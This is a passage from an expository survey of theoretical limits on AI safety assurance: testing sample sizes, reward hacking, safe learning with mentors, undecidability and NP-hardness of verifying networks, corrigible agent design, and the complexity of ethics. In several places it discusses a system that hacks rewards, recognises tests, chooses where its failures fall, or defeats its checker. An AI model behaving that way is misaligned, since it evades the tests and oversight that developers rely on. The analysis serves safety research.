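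A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. If a developer tests 100 versions and releases one that passes, each version needs about 7.6/p trials, because with more versions it is more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. The 3/p figure also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, she needs 6/p trials.

### States too rare to sample

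Nayebi's lower bound for agents that estimate each other's beliefs by sampling (his Proposition 5) also relies on rare states. Suppose two agents' priors differ by a small amount ν because they disagree only about one very rare state. A random sample reveals the disagreement only if it hits that state, which happens with probability about ν. The agents therefore need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message.

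Nayebi then chooses ν to be about e^(−D), where D is the number of states. The agents now need about e^D samples, which for 20 states is 485 million. But the exponential comes from how rare he makes the state, not from the number of states. If all 20 states were equally likely, 60 samples would be enough to have a 95% chance of hitting any particular one. (With 2^100 states, though, even equally likely ones are too rare to sample.)

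Nayebi concludes from this bound that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. The proposition shows that random sampling can miss a state. For a system to exploit that state, the reward function must also score it too highly, and the system must find it and prefer it. Nayebi attributes reward hacking to finite sampling and gives no argument for these further steps.

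A reward function can be right about states that were missing from its training data. With probability 95%, the robot that learned from 7,200 examples is right about at least 99% of actions, most of which weren't in those examples. A system may also never find a state that its overseers missed. If it learns by trial and error and reaches some state with probability 10^-12 per step, it has about one chance in a thousand of reaching that state in a billion steps.

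Nayebi's conclusion is more plausible when the system takes many more samples than its overseers. A state with probability 10^-6 has a 0.7% chance of appearing among 7,200 labelled examples, but the system will visit it about a thousand times in a billion steps. If the reward there is too high, training will make the system seek the state out, so it won't stay rare. A system that can read the program that calculates its score may not need to sample to find such a state. The risk is serious in these cases, but calling it "inevitable" is too strong.

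He also cites his lower bound for agents that have unlimited computing power and update their beliefs gradually. That bound is on the number of bits needed for agreement and doesn't cover what a system does in states that nobody has discussed.

Overseers can also search for failures deliberately, and Nayebi recommends sampling the parts of the state space where safety matters most. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and a company wants failures on those requests to make up less than one in a million of all requests. Testing this with random requests would take three million trials. If the testers draw only from the chemical requests, they need to show a failure rate below 1%, which takes about 300 trials. The result doesn't cover failures on other subjects, and the chemical requests in the test must resemble those in use.

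Partial information can speed up a search even more. A six-digit lock takes up to a million guesses, but at most 60 if it clicks whenever a digit is right. A tester who can inspect a network's internal calculations may get clues of this kind, and so may a system looking for weaknesses in its reward function. The sampling bound doesn't apply to either of them.

### Errors in the worst places

Both the learning formula and the testing rule concern the average error over one fixed distribution. Suppose a robot has an error rate of 1%, and all its errors are in situations with children, who appear in 1% of its training examples. In a shop where children are present 30% of the time, it would be wrong in 30% of situations, even though it had met its guarantee.

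Standard learning theory treats the fraction ε of failures as randomly distributed. In its plan for alignment research, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a worse possibility, in which a sufficiently advanced model could choose where the failures fall. Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs and may fail on 0.1% of them, and one of the programs controls access to the system's own code. If the ten failures are random, that program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them, but a system that chooses its failures can make sure that program is included.

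If the system can't distinguish tests from real use, it can't fail more often in use than in testing, so a low error rate still limits the damage. But the limit is now ε times the harm of the worst failure, rather than of a typical one. If the worst failure is a million times as harmful as a typical one, the same assurance requires an ε a million times smaller and a million times as many examples. If the system can recognise tests, it can avoid failing in them, so no number of successful trials shows that it is safe.

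UK AISI suggests averaging many outputs in high-stakes settings, so that no single response is decisive. This is very effective against random errors. If 11 independent answers are each wrong with probability 1%, the majority is wrong about four times in ten billion. Averaging does much less against deliberate errors, since a system that fails a particular question on purpose can give the same wrong answer all 11 times.

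Developers can reduce distribution shift by continuing to train a system while it is in use. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that this bounds only the average error, so individual errors can still occur. It asks whether developers could apply such training to candidate actions before the system carries them out, and whether they can restrict what the system can do when it fails.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

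Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the difference between its total reward and that of the best policy it could have followed. Many algorithms have an average regret per step that approaches zero because they try every option often enough to find the best one, and the loss from bad attempts is averaged over more and more steps.

This fails when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose a machine has two identical-looking levers. One produces a unit of value every day from then on, and the other breaks the machine for good. A learner that pulls either lever has a 50% chance of breaking the machine, and one that never pulls a lever gets nothing. No learner can get its average regret below one half, however long it runs. Ordinary regret bounds avoid such cases by assuming the learner can restart or always recover from its mistakes.

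Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, proved a regret bound without either assumption in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Her learner can sometimes delegate an action to an adviser. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take an optimal one with at least some fixed probability. In the lever example, a single delegation is enough.

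These conditions are useful because any action the adviser takes is safe to copy in the same state. If the adviser takes an optimal action at least 1% of the time, 300 observations in a state have a 95% chance of including one. The learner can therefore eventually perform much better than the adviser, who may choose badly 99% of the time as long as the choices are safe. In Kosoy's theorem, the average loss per step approaches zero as the learner's planning horizon grows. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the algorithm has to be adjusted in advance for a particular horizon.

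When there are many possible situations, a learner may need to ask for help a very large number of times to avoid mistakes. Suppose a mentor follows one of 2^100 possible policies, each of which chooses between two actions in every situation. A learner that follows the majority of the policies still consistent with the mentor's answers makes at most 100 mistakes if somebody corrects each one, because each correction eliminates at least half of the remaining policies. But one of those mistakes might be fatal. A learner that asks whenever any two remaining policies disagree makes no mistakes, but each answer may eliminate only one policy, so it may have to ask as many as 2^100 − 1 times.

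Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell found a compromise in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. It can ask a mentor for help and reuse the mentor's action in similar situations, where that action is nearly as safe.

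The paper first shows that, in general, a learner must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed proportion of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Copying actions from similar situations isn't enough to avoid this. Suppose 10,000 situations are evenly spaced on a scale from 0 to 1, and copying an action from a neighbour 0.0001 away can add 0.0001 to the risk. To keep the total added risk within 5%, the learner can copy at most 500 times and must ask in the other 95% of rounds. With 100,000 situations, each copy adds a tenth as much risk, but there are ten times as many situations, so the learner must still ask in 95% of rounds.

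The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online methods can learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. For this case, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, as does the proportion of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help. Regret here compares the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's. The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to keep mistakes rare and asks for help in unfamiliar situations so that each mistake is small.

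A simplified version with the 2^100 policies shows how the two parts work together. In each round, the learner considers the action that most of the remaining policies recommend. If the mentor has never chosen that action within distance r of the current point on the scale, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise, it asks with probability q. At most 100 answers can contradict the learner's choice, so it makes at most 100/q uncorrected mistakes on average, each of which adds at most r to the risk.

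Over a million rounds, setting q = 0.063 and r = 0.00003 keeps the total added risk below about 5%. The learner asks about 63,000 questions at random and at most about 67,000 more because a situation is unfamiliar, so it asks in at most about 13% of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, smaller values of q and r reduce this share to 1.3%. If describing a situation takes several numbers, there are far more unfamiliar situations and the share falls more slowly.

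*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action also affects which situations come next. Both total regret and the number of questions still grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so a learner with almost no regret may still be unsafe if the mentor is. The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts and has to know the answer, which is doubtful when the learner is more capable than the people it asks. The guarantees apply only to algorithms that ask whenever their rules require it. A neural network trained to ask for help may do so in only 99.9% of the cases where it should, and it could select which cases make up the other 0.1%.

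## Whether a given AI system can be checked for alignment

Testing a system can miss failures that occur only on rare inputs. Someone who has the system's program or weights can instead try to prove that it behaves acceptably on every input. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the checker has to handle every possible program or just one, and on whether the system and its inputs are finite.

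### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input, if it gives one. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

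The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a warehouse robot's control program ever gives a dangerous command. For any program M and input w, we can write a control program that first runs M on w without moving the robot and then, if M stops, orders the robot to drive into the nearest shelf. This control program gives a dangerous command exactly when M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

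The same argument works for any other property. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it. We can choose a second program with the opposite status and write a third that runs M on w and then behaves like the second. Whether the third program has the property depends on whether M stops on w.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. Even with a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. The paper also describes a model that would defeat any supposed checker. The model runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the verdict is "aligned" and well if the verdict is "misaligned".

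### Proving one program safe

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" but is right whenever it gives a verdict, and it allows a proof that one particular program is safe. For example, if the last step of a robot's program limits the speed it orders to one metre per second, a short proof shows that the program never orders a higher speed. A company that deploys only programs with proofs never has to classify the others, including the one that contradicts its checker.

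Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components that provably meet the standard and operations that preserve it. Their simplest example is a filter. The judge function examines each output of a model, and the system replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system meets the standard whatever the model does, as long as the model always stops. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge function, and although one for a speed limit is easy to write, nobody knows how to write one for everything people want from an AI system.

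A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly in a loop may not. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo and colleagues therefore propose a limit on the number of steps and claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. But alignment can still be undecidable if the inputs are unbounded. For example, suppose a program takes a number t, runs another program M for t steps, and gives a dangerous command if M has stopped by then. This program halts for every t, but deciding whether any t makes it dangerous means deciding whether M ever halts, which is the halting problem.

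### Checking a finite network

If a system always stops and its input has L bits, the problem is decidable because a checker can try all 2^L inputs. This method is impractical even for 100 bits, since checking about 1.3 × 10^30 inputs at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

A network is unsafe if even one input makes it behave badly, and anyone can confirm that an input does so by running the network on it. Deciding whether a bad input exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether the network is safe is in coNP. Both problems are hard even for small networks, because a small network can represent a SAT problem.

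The timetable for 50 robots, for example, became a list of 650 conditions on 150 switches. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. Let a switch equal 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of the switches a, b and c is on, and 0 if none is. Similarly, 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 unless a and b are both on. These two formulas cover every condition on the list.

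A final ReLU adds the 650 results and subtracts 649, so it outputs 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an output of 1 counts as unsafe, the network is safe exactly when no timetable exists. The network has only 651 neurons, but a fast method for checking all such networks would also give a fast way to schedule the robots.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking linear conditions on ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof concerns the hardest networks, and trained ones may be easier to check. Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou always give the correct answer eventually, and Agarwal considers them practical for moderately sized components.

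A faster method, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron could take. It never certifies an unsafe network, but it may fail to certify a safe one. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network adds x to −x. The method adds the ranges 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, which gives a range of −1 to 1, although the sum is always 0.

Agarwal tested bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but none covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of an impossibility theorem, but an exact check would have been easy. Each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its minimum on that piece is at a corner.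 With 32 inputs instead of two, there could be 4.3 billion pieces, and the exact check would soon become impractical as networks grew.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Another way to check a network is to work out how it produces its behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that account for something it does. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, a peer-reviewed paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

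Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input. Testing one circuit takes a single run, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible circuits of ten neurons. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even testing a candidate is a coNP problem. They also found that many versions of the search remain hard when particular features of the network or circuit are small, and that many are hard to approximate.

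Some less ambitious searches are easy. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so. An algorithm can find one by removing neurons one at a time. The full network reproduces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so some removal must break it, and the circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that play no part in the behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees.

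### Claims that certification is impossible

Some papers use results like these to argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system. Prominent examples are *The Alignment Trap*, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* and Agarwal's paper, all preprints with no sign of peer review. They start from standard theorems, but their broader conclusions depend on modelling choices and, in places, on mistakes.

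*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe, highly capable AI is impossible on geometric, computational, statistical and other grounds. Its proof that checking a system for perfect safety is coNP-complete is standard and works much like the timetable network. Yao extends the proof to systems that may fail on a small fraction of inputs, but it covers only fractions below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits.

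Yao argues that high-stakes systems need a failure rate of at most 10^−9 and that this is within the hard range. But 10^−9 is below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits, only if m is 29 or less. A system with 29 input bits has 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. For larger systems, the proof doesn't apply at that tolerance, and about three billion random trials without a failure would be good evidence that the rate is low enough. Yao replies to such objections that a capable system will seek out its own worst cases, so a low average failure rate provides little reassurance. That is a good reason to want perfect safety, for which the hardness result does hold.

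Yao's geometric argument fails. Yao claims that safe networks have measure zero among all possible weight settings, so training would almost never find one. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If so, a network whose margin is above the minimum stays safe under small enough changes to its weights, and the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. The expected number would have been zero if safe policies had measure zero.

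Another of Yao's theorems assumes that exactly one policy is safe, so the fraction of safe policies is 2^−1024 when there are ten input bits. If only one of the 1,024 possible inputs could lead to harm, half of all policies would be safe.

Agarwal concludes that no checker can be *sound* (never certifying a misaligned system), *complete* (never rejecting an aligned one) and *tractable* (running in polynomial time) all at once. This follows from Rice's theorem for programs in general, and from NP-hardness for finite networks, assuming P ≠ NP. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are finite networks, because they have finite precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once.

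Agarwal adds a second argument, meant to hold even if P equals NP. A tractable checker can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might match an aligned one on all of them. The argument works for a checker that has access only to the system's outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even a checker that can't read θ could distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 with one test, at the input 0.05.

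Restricting the checker to tests is a modelling choice. If P equalled NP, a checker with access to a finite network's weights could be sound, complete and tractable for any standard that is easy to apply to a single input. The trilemma is still useful for describing methods. Exact solvers lack tractability, bound propagation lacks completeness, and benchmark scores lack soundness.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that can run any program and keep rewriting themselves. It uses Rice's theorem and Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. These results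 are standard, but requiring a certificate that covers every possible finite computer at once is a modelling choice. A company needs to check only the computer it has, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is decidable, though it may be PSPACE-hard.

He then turns to self-modification. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification leaves it answering at most one. The modification always makes a safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that is told the current version is safe can always answer "unsafe" for the next. The undecidable question is whether the current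 version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a system can be permanently certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing. But a robot could rewrite its route planner every day while a module it can't alter limits its speed, and a proof about that module would cover every later version of the robot. He acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem. He counts the restricted system as less than fully general, so the conflict he finds between safety and generality depends on how he defines generality.

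He also argues that supervising one AI system with another leads to an endless regress, because the supervisor must be as powerful as the system it checks. But checking a proof takes much less power than finding one, so a short, fixed program can check a proof that the AI system supplies.

Ball and co-authors (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably prevent harmful use.

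### Designing a system to accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent designed to be corrigible. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores instead of a single reward. From most to least heavily weighted, the scores are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

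Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score is between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval raises the first score from −1 to 1, which is worth 20 points. By acting without approval, the agent could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in total. It would gain nothing on the second score, because waiting doesn't damage the off switch. The agent therefore always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, any optimal agent with suitable weights also keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

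Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. The bound on the probability of a violation is proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The theorem requires the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Under his formulas, that is possible only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than one eleventh of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only agents that barely plan ahead. Even at one twelfth, the bound for ten rounds includes a factor of about 5.6 billion, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Developers would also have to measure truthfulness and irreversible effects accurately, which Nayebi treats as an ordinary machine-learning problem.

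Because an attacker might replace an agent's values after deployment, a checker may have to handle arbitrary agents. Nayebi shows that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, using an agent that violates it exactly if some program halts. The question becomes decidable if the checker considers only a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can then answer it in polynomial time.

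This claim seems too strong, because he defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. Suppose the environment sets the 150 timetable switches at random, and the agent misbehaves if they form a valid timetable. The probability of a violation in one step is then zero exactly when no valid timetable exists, so an efficient check would solve an NP-complete problem. The claim is much more plausible if the probability is known to be either zero or at least, say, 1%, because 300 trials would then be enough for 95% confidence. Either way, a successful check covers only the steps examined, so an agent could pass it and misbehave one step later.

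### Short explanations instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for something weaker than a proof. Its *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, published in 2025, is that if a computation has a certain property that would be extremely unlikely in a random computation, then the property has a short explanation that a computer can check.

ARC states the conjecture for reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that scramble 3n bits in a way that can be undone. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the scrambling were completely random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 would. The probability that none would is about 10^−445, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has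 some structure that accounts for it.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it. The checker must accept every circuit with the property when given the right advice, and must reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. This matters because the absence of a bad input is a coNP statement, and if NP differs from coNP, some such statements have no short proofs.

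ARC hopes that similar explanations exist for neural networks. If a network never produces a certain kind of harmful output, there may be a reason in its weights that is short enough to check, even when a proof would be too long. The conjecture is only about whether an explanation exists, so finding one might take exponential time even if the conjecture is true. Accepting an explanation would also carry some risk, since the network could be one of the exceptions that the checker wrongly accepts.

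## What NP-hardness shows about following instructions and moral rules

A proof that a system never produces a forbidden output is useful only if the system and its developers have correctly understood what people want to forbid. People state instructions and moral rules in ordinary words, which often have several meanings. Some researchers use NP-hardness to argue that no efficient method can reliably interpret such rules, always act morally or learn to behave like a person. Most of the proofs are short, and the dispute is about whether the formal problems resemble the real tasks.

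### Looking for a consistent reading

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers an AI system with three principles: be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each has two possible meanings:

- "Helpful" means providing what users request, or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods, or actively correcting misconceptions.
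- "Privacy" means not sharing data externally, or not recording conversations.

A *reading* picks one meaning for each word, so there are eight readings. Constraints determine which combinations of meanings are allowed. The problem is to decide whether any reading meets all the constraints.

Young proves that this is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, in which each condition, or *clause*, offers three alternatives. Each switch in the formula becomes an ambiguous word whose first meaning stands for "off" and whose second stands for "on", and each clause becomes a constraint. Suppose the switches x, y and z stand for "helpful", "honest" and "privacy", and the formula has three clauses.

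| Clause | Constraint on meaning | Reading it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | At least one word has its second meaning | All three words have their first meaning |
| not x, or not y, or not z | At least one word has its first meaning | All three words have their second meaning |
| not x, or y, or z | If "helpful" has its second meaning, so does "honest" or "privacy" | Only "helpful" has its second meaning |

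Five readings remain. In one, "honest" means correcting misconceptions and the other two words have their first meanings, so turning y on and the other switches off satisfies the formula. The same translation works for any number of switches and clauses, so a fast method for finding consistent readings would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A proposed reading can be checked quickly against the constraints, so the problem is also in NP and is therefore NP-complete. Young summarises the result in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), published in the proceedings of the AIES conference on AI and ethics.

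This reduction does little more than relabel a 3-SAT formula. The constraints come from the formula, and the proof does not use the meanings of the words. The theorem therefore matters for real instructions only if their meanings can constrain one another in the patterns that make 3-SAT hard.

Young's own example is simple, with only two constraints. If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations, because good answers need the history. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Each constraint involves only two words, and SAT with two alternatives per clause is in P, as is scheduling with two time slots.

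The constraints are also *Horn clauses*, which can be written as "if these things hold, then so does that one", with no choice between conclusions. A computer can check such rules by applying them until nothing new follows. For instance, if "privacy" means not recording, then "helpful" must mean serving best interests, and nothing more follows. Young recommends writing principles with a structure like this, or in modules that share few words. If 100 ambiguous words with two readings each fall into ten unconnected groups of ten, a checker needs to try only 1,024 combinations per group, or 10,240 in total, instead of 2^100.

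Young also proposes a rule of thumb that if a system answers a complicated request quickly, it can't have fully verified its interpretation. This doesn't follow from NP-hardness, which concerns how the worst-case time grows with the size of the problem. Twenty ambiguous words with two meanings each have about a million readings, and a computer can try them all in a moment. Developers can also check a fixed list of principles once, before anyone uses the system.

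One of Young's examples comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises answers according to written principles. A prompt asks how an answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and Young compares this to a clause with seven alternatives. But an acceptable answer has to avoid all seven faults, so the model can check for them one at a time. Judging whether an answer is unethical may be very hard, but not because it requires searching through combinations.

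Young argues that even if typical cases are easy, attackers will look for the hard ones. However, a checker can stop after a fixed time and either refuse the request or ask a person. An attacker could then make the system less useful, but couldn't get a request approved just by making it hard to interpret.

A consistent reading may not be the intended one, which is a bigger problem. The five readings left in the example differ on every word. Young therefore suggests a stricter test, which requires that a consistent reading exists and that all consistent readings match on the safety-critical words. Young conjectures that this problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition.

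The conjecture is correct. To prove it, we start with two 3-SAT formulas, A and B, that have no switches in common, and add a new switch t as an extra alternative in every clause of B. A standard trick splits the longer clauses back into clauses of three. A consistent reading exists exactly when A can be satisfied, because turning t on satisfies every clause of B. If A can be satisfied, t can always be on, and it can be off only if B can be satisfied too. All readings therefore agree on t exactly when B can't be satisfied. Deciding whether A is satisfiable and B is not is a standard DP-complete problem.

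### The complexity of moral theories

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies what it would take for a machine to follow the main theories of ethics. It introduces the subject with a salad bar. If the tastes of 30 ingredients add up, a customer can make the best salad by taking everything that tastes good. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be terrible together, so the customer may have to consider whole combinations. There are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years.

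Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, leads to similar problems. Suppose a charity can fund any of 30 projects. If their benefits add up and money is unlimited, it should fund every project that does more good than harm, which takes 30 checks. But the problem becomes NP-hard if projects can interfere with each other, even if only in pairs. For example, suppose each project does one unit of good, but funding both projects in a clashing pair loses two units. The best selection is the largest set of projects that don't clash, and finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem. If projects can only help each other, the problem is easy again.

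If every combination can have an unrelated value, as in the salad example, the charity has to evaluate all of them, just as the robots' scheduler had to ask about every pair sharing a slot. But real benefits are usually related to some degree, and the amount of structure they have greatly affects how much the charity has to evaluate.

Stenseke also finds that it can be intractable to work out causes under uncertainty or to act in a changing environment that the agent sees only in part. Computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks, a standard model of uncertain causes, is NP-hard.

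In duty-based ethics, comparing an act with a list of specific prohibitions takes one check per rule. General rules are harder to apply. Under Immanuel Kant's test, for example, one may act on a principle only if one could will that everybody act on it, and determining this may require predicting how large numbers of people would respond to one another. Stenseke counts such strategic dynamics among the sources of intractability, along with logic and the meanings of moral terms.

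How hard it is to derive duties from a set of statements depends on the logic used to write them. Deciding whether a conclusion follows is coNP-complete in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements using words like "and", "not" and "if". It is PSPACE-complete in standard deontic logic, which adds "it is obligatory that", and undecidable in first-order logic, which can express "everyone who makes a promise must keep it". First-order rules are much easier to apply if they are Horn-like, meaning that each draws a single conclusion from a list of conditions, and contain no nested expressions.

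Stenseke treats virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, as a problem of learning from experience. The warehouse robot with 2^100 candidate rules needed only about 7,200 examples to reach a 1% error rate. One hundred yes-or-no features can describe 2^100 situations, and if the rules were unrestricted, the robot could not infer the right action in one situation from the right action in another.

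Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be hard. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved this in 1988 for rules that list three sufficient grounds for acting, such as "tell him if he asked and is well, or if he is in danger, or if his family agrees". Under a standard assumption, no efficient learner can always find an accurate rule of that form. However, a learner can learn the same behaviour in polynomial time if it is allowed to write its rule as a list of necessary conditions instead.

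Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is plausible if "perfect" means finding the best act in every possible case within a reasonable time, but then perfect moral people are impossible too. Many consequentialists say that their theory describes what makes an act right and that people should usually decide in simpler ways. Intractability is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that we are obliged to do the best act and that obligations must be within our power.

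Stenseke sees a practical trade-off between optimal and efficient decisions, and finds advantages in combining rules with attention to outcomes. For example, a system could use a few prohibitions to cut a thousand options to ten, then compare the consequences of those ten. It might miss the best option, but it would need to predict only ten outcomes.

### Whether machines can learn human-like behaviour

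Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, whatever learning method anyone invents.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data about human behaviour, in the form of pairs drawn from a distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation s, described in n bits, and something a person might do in it. For each situation, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours, out of a larger set B of possible ones. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

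Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

This means A must beat a random choice of behaviour by at least ε(n), and the engineer only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both quantities may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, an advantage of 1 in 10,000 is enough. If there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like, A needs to be right only 50.01% of the time.

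The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a supply of random pairs, each made up of a string of bits and a yes-or-no label. In every allowed input, either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always tell which is the case.

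Suppose an efficient learner could solve the engineer's problem, and say one run in 100 produces a program that is right 60% of the time. We could then run the learner 300 times on the labelled pairs and test each resulting program on 2,000 new pairs. If a perfect program exists, there is a 95% chance that at least one run succeeds, and its program will almost certainly score above 55%. If no program beats guessing, each program has about four chances in a million of scoring that high. The learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such learner can exist.

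Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the engineer's task, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution produced the labelled pairs. A learner could work on human behaviour and fail on those pairs, in which case we would learn nothing from running it on them. The proof shows only that no efficient learner works on every distribution, which theorists already knew.

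Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human-like AI in the proof with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The same mathematics would then imply that networks can't learn a task they have been learning since 2012. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a great deal of structure. "The" makes up about 5% of English text, so a program that always guesses "the" as the next word is right about one time in 20, while a random choice from 50,000 words would be right one time in 50,000. The program is far from human-like, but it predicts this one kind of behaviour much better than chance.

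The length limit matters as well. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a program much longer than k might still predict the labels. The reduction therefore doesn't cover learners that may produce much longer programs than necessary. (Cryptography gives separate reasons to believe that some easily computed functions are unlearnable at any program length.)

One defence of the theorem is that human behaviour includes arbitrary computations. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can solve new problems of any kind, and that with pen and paper they can in principle compute anything a computer can. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and that it isn't obvious they execute arbitrary algorithms. Learning might also be easier if the data included what people wrote down. A learner couldn't predict messages encrypted with a secret key, but Guerzhoy doesn't consider that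 an interesting failure.

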